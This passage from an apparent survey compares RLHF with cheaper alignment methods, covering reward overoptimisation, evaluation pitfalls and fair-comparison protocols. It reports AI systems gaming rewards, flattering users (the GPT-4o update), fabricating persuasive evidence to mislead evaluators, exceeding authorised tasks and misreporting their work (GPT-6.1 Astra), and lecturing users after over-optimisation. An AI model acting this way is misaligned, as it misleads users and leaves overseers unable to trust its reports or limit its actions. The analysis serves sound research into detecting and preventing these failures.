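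Tables that collect results from many papers need even more care. Raheja and Pochhi list length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3 8B of 31.5 for SimPO, 28.4 for PPO, 26.3 for ORPO, 25.1 for DPO and 23.6 for KTO, and they recommend SimPO as the default for most developers. But they don't explain where the figures come from, and they cite the InstructGPT paper for the PPO result, although that paper appeared two years before Llama 3. They also summarize Ivison and colleagues as finding that DPO can match PPO given high-quality data, but PPO led by 1.2 points on the best dataset in that study, as large a lead as on any other.

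Readers can't use the survey's table to rank the methods, because the gaps between them are different in Yang and colleagues' experiment. ORPO is 1.2 points ahead of DPO in the survey but 7.8 points behind it in the experiment, and SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 6.4 points to 0.8. The table is still useful for finding the original SimPO, ORPO and KTO papers, where a reader can check the base model, data and judge used for each number.

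## What does RLHF itself fail to deliver?

A cheaper method that matched RLHF in every respect would also have its faults. Earlier sections described two, less varied output and, with some recipes, lost capability. Others come from the reward, because a reward model only approximates what labellers prefer, and labellers sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

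Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation models against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and had labellers compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Models that moved slightly away from the SFT model improved. As models moved further, labellers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward model scores rose.

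One cause is that reward models learn shortcuts. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training against that reward model encourages longer summaries than people want.

Measuring the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model, whose score they call the gold reward.

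Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model. The change in gold reward closely followed these formulas for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ mainly sets how fast the gold reward rises and $\beta$ how soon it starts to fall (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the gain is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples. With 6 samples $d$ is about 1, and with 22,000 it is about 3, but the gain is about 0.75 in both cases.

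Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain. But at equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher.

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mainly because optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but stop being better beyond some length. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varied as much as the quality did, half of every gain in the score would be real, so the gold reward would rise more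 slowly than the score but never fall.

One test prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy gave it nearly four times the sponge's score, but the gold model gave it a much lower one. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated above the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes. The researchers warn that results on single questions are much noisier than the averages.

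### Which remedies help?

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective had the same effect as stopping training early. It gave no more gold reward at a given distance from the SFT model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

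Collecting new labels during training should help more. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. The researchers derived this prediction but did not test it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to go. In a simplified model, where the qualities of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, they prove that the gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most

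$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The return on extra labels falls quickly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%. The KL budget should also grow with the logarithm of $M$, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more. Experiments over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, fitted the predicted shape well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

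Another remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble, so that an answer has to score well on more than one of them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The title of one of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Methods that avoid reinforcement learning can also suffer from overoptimization. Best-of-n has the same kind of curve as reinforcement learning, though 16 samples move the model at most 1.84 nats, which limits the damage. DPO trains no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates for DPO and similar methods also follow Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. A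 fixed prompt and SFT on a fixed dataset have no reward to exploit, unless a developer tries many versions and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

Defenders of RLHF can fairly reply that a competent developer stops training before quality peaks, and that the models people preferred to SFT in the studies from 2020 to 2023 had not gone far past the peak. But finding the peak takes new human judgements, because the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

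### Do people reward agreement?

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a second kind of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what they actually want. Sycophancy is the best-known example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user reveals in the prompt.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined helpfulness comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. It described each pair of answers with 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so their choices favoured both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

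However, agreeing with the user is often right, and a count of agreeable answers doesn't separate flattery from confirming a correct claim. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in three sets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An LLM judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user and classified the user's claim. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The last column gives the difference between "more" and "less" for invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

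| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception for moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, slightly favoured answers that pushed back, so the preference depends on who judges and what they are asked to judge.

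A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the model. Suppose an SFT model endorses a certain false claim 20% of the time, and labellers choose the endorsing answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. At the RLHF optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds of endorsement by 55, as in the earlier example on variety, so the model now endorses the claim 93% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a good reward model also penalises errors. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels they examined, so their small percentages don't show that the effect on a model would be small.

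They did train models against AI judges. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another for the opposite of each. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on the rubrics for the values and 36.9% when trained on the opposite ones. The gap is modest, and the team had searched for values likely to produce one. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Replacing human labellers with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, because the judge's instructions can reward agreement too.

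### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem appeared in a commercial product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

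The tests before release did not stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reaction. It therefore took user approval as evidence that the model was ready, even though user approval had helped to cause the fault.

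OpenAI's published specification for its models prohibited sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025), but training still produced it. However, OpenAI also said that another reward signal had previously kept sycophancy down. This suggests a defence of RLHF, which is that OpenAI had balanced its rewards badly and better rewards could fix the problem.

Some evidence supports that defence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 released models. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Most or all of these models have probably had preference training, so such training doesn't have to make a model very sycophantic.

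Cheaper methods don't reliably avoid sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) found that large models repeat a user's views even before RLHF, so a prompted base model may do it too. DPO more than doubled unwarranted agreement in Olmo 3 7B, and SFT on a sycophantic teacher's answers would train the student to be sycophantic too.

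Prompts can reduce sycophancy or increase it. OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o by changing the system prompt, before fully withdrawing the update. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The prompting studies in the earlier sections did not test sycophancy, so it is unknown how sycophantic URIAL is compared with a released chat model.

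### Wrong answers that look right

Users can often recognise flattery, but persuasive mistakes are harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes mistakes more persuasive. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a text of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve coding problems. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

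The researchers compared each SFT model with the same model after PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The last column covers questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
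| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After PPO, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They weren't careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

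After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the PPO model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The PPO model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the SFT model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

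The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF in the strict sense, because its reward didn't come from a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because evaluators relied on a few simple tests, and it predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another person's verdict would. The reading result with the Chatbot Arena reward is closer to common practice, although both experiments used small models and gave evaluators little time.

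When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the reward was at fault, not PPO. Defenders can fairly conclude that RLHF needs better judges, such as experts with more time or people with AI assistance. For maths and code, verifiable rewards already avoid the problem if the tests are thorough.

In this comparison, SFT was the better method for anyone who has to catch errors. The SFT models also invented evidence, but their inventions were easier to spot. SFT on a chatbot's answers did not have this advantage, since the imitation models of Gudibande and colleagues fooled crowdworkers much as the RLHF models did. Wen and colleagues did not test best-of-n or DPO, but both select for whatever the judges approve of, so they could plausibly have the same effect as RLHF.

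### How much safety comes from the preference stage?

LIMA handled malicious requests poorly, but this is weak evidence that SFT is not enough for safety, because its training data had only 13 safety examples. Tülu 3 had far more in its SFT data, and it scored higher on safety before DPO than after. Measuring what a preference stage adds requires a pipeline that trains for safety with both SFT and a reward, and tests the model after each.

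To develop Constitutional AI, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic started with an assistant that earlier RLHF had trained only to be helpful. They gave it harmful requests, then had it criticise its answers against a written principle and rewrite them. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced the first model. That model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and an AI judge chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

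Crowdworkers found the SFT model less harmful than the assistant trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. Reinforcement learning on the same principles then made it more helpful and the least harmful of all. This gain didn't require human judgements of harm, though the SFT examples came from a model that had already been through RLHF. With too much reinforcement learning on the principles, the model became over-optimised and lectured users or added stock phrases of comfort.

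OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar two-stage method to reasoning models. In the first stage, SFT teaches the model to recall the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. A model with the policy in its prompt generates the examples, and SFT then trains on them without the policy in the prompt, as in context distillation. In the second stage, a judge model that can read the policy supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Using safety data in only one stage gave results between those of the full method and those of a model with no safety training.

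Both studies favour SFT followed by reinforcement learning over SFT alone. But in both, the reward for safe behaviour came from a model applying written rules, not from people's preferences, and SFT alone produced a good part of the improvement. A developer that can't run reinforcement learning can therefore still get some of the benefit if it has a strong model to write the training examples.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

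Such comparisons miss a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which is that much of the safety training had gone into choosing an answer's opening words. They compared chat models with their base models on harmful requests and found that the probabilities differed mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. When they started a base model's answer with a few words of refusal, it usually went on to refuse and was almost as safe as the chat model.

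RLHF can easily produce a model whose safety depends on its opening words, because a model that reliably opens with "I cannot" already gets a high reward. On-policy training then produces almost no answers that begin badly, so the model gets little practice recovering from a bad start. SFT on ordinary refusals has the same gap because every example is safe from its first word.

This kind of safety training can cost far less to undo than to create, and further training for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens it by accident. A high refusal rate in a standard test therefore measures how a model behaves before anyone modifies it, which is useful to know but shows only a limited kind of safety.

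This changes how to interpret URIAL's good safety scores. Like RLHF, URIAL's prompt acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, which may be why its scores came close to RLHF's. The prompt also doesn't protect a base model whose weights are public, since anyone can leave it out.

The defenders' best reply is that the weakness can be reduced. Qi and colleagues made a model more robust by training it on examples that start badly and then return to a refusal. Since this was supervised training, a cheaper method could use it too. Deliberative alignment may also help by making the model reason about a policy before it answers, but a better score on difficult requests doesn't prove that the training is hard to remove.

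### Agents that exceed their instructions

Developers now also train assistants to carry out long tasks with tools, where a model can do harm through its actions as well as its words. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

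Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had meanwhile become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Rewarding finished work could plausibly encourage a model to overstep, but that is speculation in this case. None of the reports blames RLHF, and OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced the decision.

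OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company evidently still expects better rewards to fix the deceptive behaviour. The reported cancellation also shows that a developer with far more resources than any academic group can run a full training pipeline and end up with a model it won't release.

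No one seems to have tested whether cheaper methods would do better than RLHF at keeping a model within its instructions during an hour of unsupervised work, or at getting it to report truthfully on that work afterwards. LIMA, URIAL and proxy-tuning were evaluated on answers to requests, and a base model with three examples in its prompt is seldom capable enough to work as an agent. A tie with an RLHF model on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench doesn't show how either model would behave when working unsupervised.

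## What makes a comparison with RLHF fair?

A cheaper method can tie with RLHF because it is equally good, or because the comparison could not have shown a difference. Readers can check whether both sides used the same base model, how much effort went into each, and whether the gap is larger than the noise. The LLM judge is harder to check. The base model itself is also harder to check now that developers train it partly on assistant-style answers.

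### Unequal starting points and unequal effort

LIMA and the commercial models it was compared with had different base models, so the results mixed the effects of tuning and pretraining. Even with the same base model, a weak baseline can favour either side. Two of the InstructGPT paper's authors each spent only an hour looking for good prefixes for the prompted baseline, which probably made RLHF look better. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because Dubois and colleagues kept its answers short to fit into the simulated judges' context.

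The prompt format can matter even more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family in four formats. The table gives their average accuracy over five maths benchmarks. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model R1-Zero, describes a conversation with an assistant that thinks before it answers.

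| Format | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues found that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds, so part of the measured gain is only recovery of ability the model already had. Someone who tested the 7B model only with the R1 template would conclude that it couldn't do maths, and would credit any later accuracy to training.

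Sampling settings can mislead in the same way. In one case, they brought a base model with no examples in its prompt most of the way to URIAL's score. But a fair comparison can still use different settings for each method. AlpacaFarm used a temperature of 1.0 for best-of-n, which needs varied answers to choose from, and 0.7 for the other methods. Each method should get the settings that suit it, found with a similar amount of searching on prompts outside the test.

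The choice of test prompts can also hide a difference between methods. With URIAL, GPT-4's base model was 1 point behind the finished GPT-4 in the first turn of MT-Bench and 4 points behind in the second. AlpacaEval would miss most of that gap because its 805 instructions have only one turn each.

### How large a difference is real?

The standard error of a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is roughly

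$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is 2.5 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. Showing that a 1-point gap is unlikely to be chance would take about 19,000 prompts, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts, because a difficult prompt then affects both.

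The judge also adds noise. Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral 7B v0.2 without examples in two experiments and report first-turn MT-Bench scores of 6.61 and 6.52. They attribute such variation to the GPT-4 judge. A lead of a tenth of a point on that benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

Randomness in training adds more error. Ettinger and colleagues ran one stage of training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model twice with different random seeds, and the two models differed by about 3 points on GSM Symbolic, a test of school maths. The formula above doesn't cover this source of error, and measuring it requires training a model more than once.

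### What does agreement with people prove?

The usual argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In AlpacaFarm, the rates were 65% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. LIMA reports higher figures, 78% between GPT-4 and crowdworkers and 82% between crowdworkers, but it gives half a point when only one of the two judges calls a tie. Under that rule, two people choosing at random among win, loss and tie would score 56%. The sample also had only 50 comparisons.

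Similar agreement with people on single answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will pick the right model. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a judge agrees with them 65% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, it will prefer A on 53% of prompts, so over many prompts A still wins, but by a smaller margin. If B's answers are longer and every mistake favours the longer answer, the judge will prefer A on only 25% of prompts, so B wins, and testing on more prompts won't correct the error.

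The risk is greater when similar judges supply both the training data and the final score. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when people judged a PPO model trained on the simulated preferences, it won 43% of comparisons, while the SFT model it started from won 44%.

Part of the cause was the random label noise that Dubois and colleagues had added to imitate human inconsistency. PPO trained on the choices of a single, consistent GPT-4 judge had a 50% win rate when people judged its outputs, still below the 55% for PPO trained on human choices. But when that GPT-4 judge both labeled the training data and evaluated the results, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, whereas people had preferred PPO.

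### Correcting for length

The best-documented bias among judges is a preference for long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer concisely, as they usually would, or in as much detail as possible. The table gives the models' win rates under these three instructions, in that order, against GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers.

| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
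|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against itself by 41 points.

The correction fits a statistical model to the judge's choices. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats the opponent $b$ on instruction $x$ as

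$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's length bias. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. After fitting all the terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

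Suppose a model wins 60% of the time, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 1. If we ignore the last term, the log-odds of winning are 0.41, and length adds $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ to them. Subtracting the length contribution gives log-odds of −0.36, or a corrected win rate of 41%.

Across 38 models, the correction for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. It lowered the rank of open models trained with RLHF the most. Raw win rates can therefore make a cheaper method that produces short answers look much worse than it should against such a model.

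The correction has limits too. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* treats the whole effect of length as bias, although a longer answer may contain something the user needed. The method also doesn't adjust for numbered lists or a friendly tone, which URIAL's and RIDE's examples add deliberately. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the estimate is reliable only if each model gives both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If a model's answers are always longer than the opponent's, as in the example above, the data can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

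### What an 80.9% win rate still tells

A model can score highly with an LLM judge without answering the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that return the same irrelevant text whatever the instruction. The best of these texts got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best verified results for real models at the time were 57.5%, 82.6% and 8.96. Length control raised the null model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 76.9% because its text was short. An honest developer wouldn't submit such a text, but the result shows how far a judge's verdict can be from what any person would choose.

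A real model with only 4 billion parameters has since come close to that score. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes DPPO, a variant of PPO that limits how much probability moves. PPO limits the proportion by which a token's probability may change, so it blocks a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves far more probability. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct against an openly available reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.

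| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

Qi and colleagues call the DPPO result a new record on the benchmark's community leaderboard. But the starting model already beat GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's fixed opponent. Against an opponent that weak, the benchmark separates models poorly. An improvement that would raise a 50% win rate by 5 points raises an 80.9% win rate by only about 3.

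Most of GRPO's gain also comes from shorter answers. Its raw win rate rose by less than 3 points, but its answers became 44% shorter, so its length-controlled win rate rose by almost 18 points. Winning about as often with much shorter answers is useful to readers, but it isn't what most people would expect from an 18-point improvement in chat quality.

The researchers reported the model from step 150 because later versions had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which they interpret as reward hacking. Using AlpacaEval to decide when to stop makes their reported score somewhat too high. The paper is also inconsistent about the source of the training prompts, which is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in the main text but UltraFeedback in the appendix.

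The score is still useful for comparing models within this experiment, because all three share a base model and a judge. DPPO's raw win rate is 7.7 points higher than GRPO's, a gap well beyond sampling error, though each method was run only once. The score can't show that a 4-billion-parameter model is better than larger ones with lower scores in other papers, or that it is safe, truthful or good at long conversations.

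Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2 despite these problems, including for Olmo 3 and the 2026 CPO experiments. Others have added or moved to harder tests. Amazon's Rufus-Air team used Arena-Hard v2 to test chat quality, Multi-challenge to test conversations and IFBench to test how well the model follows exact instructions. IFBench checks responses automatically, so a pleasant style can't raise the score, but it measures only a small part of what preference training is meant to improve.

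### Base models that have already seen assistants

To test whether a prompt can replace tuning, researchers need a model without that tuning, and recent base models may not qualify. Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and SFT, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. For OLMo 2, this mixture included 17 billion tokens of FLAN's instruction data, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

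Olmo 3 went further. About 6% of its 100 billion mid-training tokens were instructions with answers, and another 8% were reasoning traces, many of them written by finished models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The instruction data included 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3's SFT set, almost 1,500 times as much text as LIMA's dataset. Ettinger and colleagues included this material to prepare the model for later training. In a test that kept the total number of tokens the same, it also raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its maths score from 43.1 to 48.7.

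They left out the special markers of the chat format because a base model began producing them in its answers after training on them. With the markers, measured accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49% to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A base model can therefore have been trained on over a million assistant-style examples and still look untuned when tested with a chat template.

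The Qwen2.5 base models show how strong the effect can be. When Liu and colleagues gave them 500 maths questions without a template, the models tried to answer every one instead of continuing the text. The researchers call these models "already SFT-like" and suspect that pretraining included questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and the researchers consider it a nearly pure base model.

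Some base models may also have seen the test questions or close copies. Lambert describes models whose benchmark scores rose after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Such rewards should help only if the data is contaminated in certain ways. He considers contamination a substantial problem for many early studies of verifiable rewards that used Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. But leaked questions don't always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their candidate mid-training data, and the model did better on that benchmark after they removed the copies.

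A good result from prompting one of these models partly reflects earlier supervised training that went by another name. This hardly matters to someone choosing a model to use, because the base model is available and works, but it matters a great deal to someone testing the superficial alignment hypothesis. Such a test needs a base model with published training data, ideally a checkpoint from before mid-training, and should include the model's score when given only the question.

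### When does a prompt cost more than training?

A prompt needs no training but adds computation to every query. Processing a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because the model must also work out how to change each weight. LIMA's dataset has $T$ = 750,000 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues trained for $E$ = 15 epochs, or passes over the data. A prompt like URIAL's adds $P$ = 1,000 tokens to each query. For a model with $N$ parameters, the number of queries $Q$ at which the prompt has used as much computation as the training is

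$$Q = \frac{6N \times T \times E}{2N \times P} = \frac{3 \times 750{,}000 \times 15}{1{,}000} = 33{,}750$$

Model size cancels out. Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint between the 5th and 10th epochs, so counting only the training that went into the chosen model would lower the figure to between 11,250 and 22,500. Trying ten training settings would raise the original figure to 337,500.

Prefix caching avoids most of the computation that URIAL's prompt would otherwise add to each query. The prompt is always the same, so a server can process it once, store the intermediate results and reuse them. New tokens must still attend to the prompt's 1,000 tokens, but in a model like LLaMA 65B this adds only about 2% to the computation for each new token. The stored results take up about 2.6 gigabytes, which all queries can share. Caching doesn't work for methods that retrieve different examples for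 each query.

The next table compares this compute with the compute used to train LIMA and InstructGPT. InstructGPT's SFT and PPO together took 64.9 petaflop/s-days. The estimates are based on 500 tokens per query, including the question and answer, and on 300-token answers for best-of-16.

| Method | Queries to equal LIMA's training | Queries to equal InstructGPT's SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token prompt, no caching | 33,750 | 16 million |
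| The same prompt, cached | about 3.3 million | about 2.4 billion |
| Best-of-16, without scoring | 7,500 | 3.6 million |

With caching, the size of the model no longer cancels exactly, so the middle row uses the dimensions of LLaMA 65B and GPT-3.

Collecting data often costs more than computation. LIMA's training data included 200 answers written by hand, and AlpacaFarm's human preferences cost $3,000, whereas URIAL needed only three examples. A fine-tuned model also needs its own copy of the weights in memory, while a prompted base model can serve several tasks at once. For a small tool, few methods will therefore cost less than a fixed prompt. For a popular assistant, a cached prompt costs so little that the choice of method should depend on the quality of the answers.

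### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Start every method from the same base model, and say what instruction data its pretraining and mid-training included. Report the base model's score with the best simple format, as well as the scores just before and after preference training.
2. Give each method the same budget for trying prompts, training settings and sampling settings. Choose them on separate prompts, and run the final test once.
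3. Include conversations of several turns, with follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers.
4. Test safety with both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar. Test honesty with questions whose answers are known, including some where the user states a false belief.
5. Use an LLM judge that did not help to produce the training data, and report raw and length-controlled win rates with their margins of error. Have people check a random sample of the verdicts, with enough time to verify facts. Train each model at least twice if the claimed lead is small.
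6. Add up the total cost for a stated number of queries. Include human labour, failed training runs, extra computation per answer, and any reward model or stronger assistant that the method borrows.
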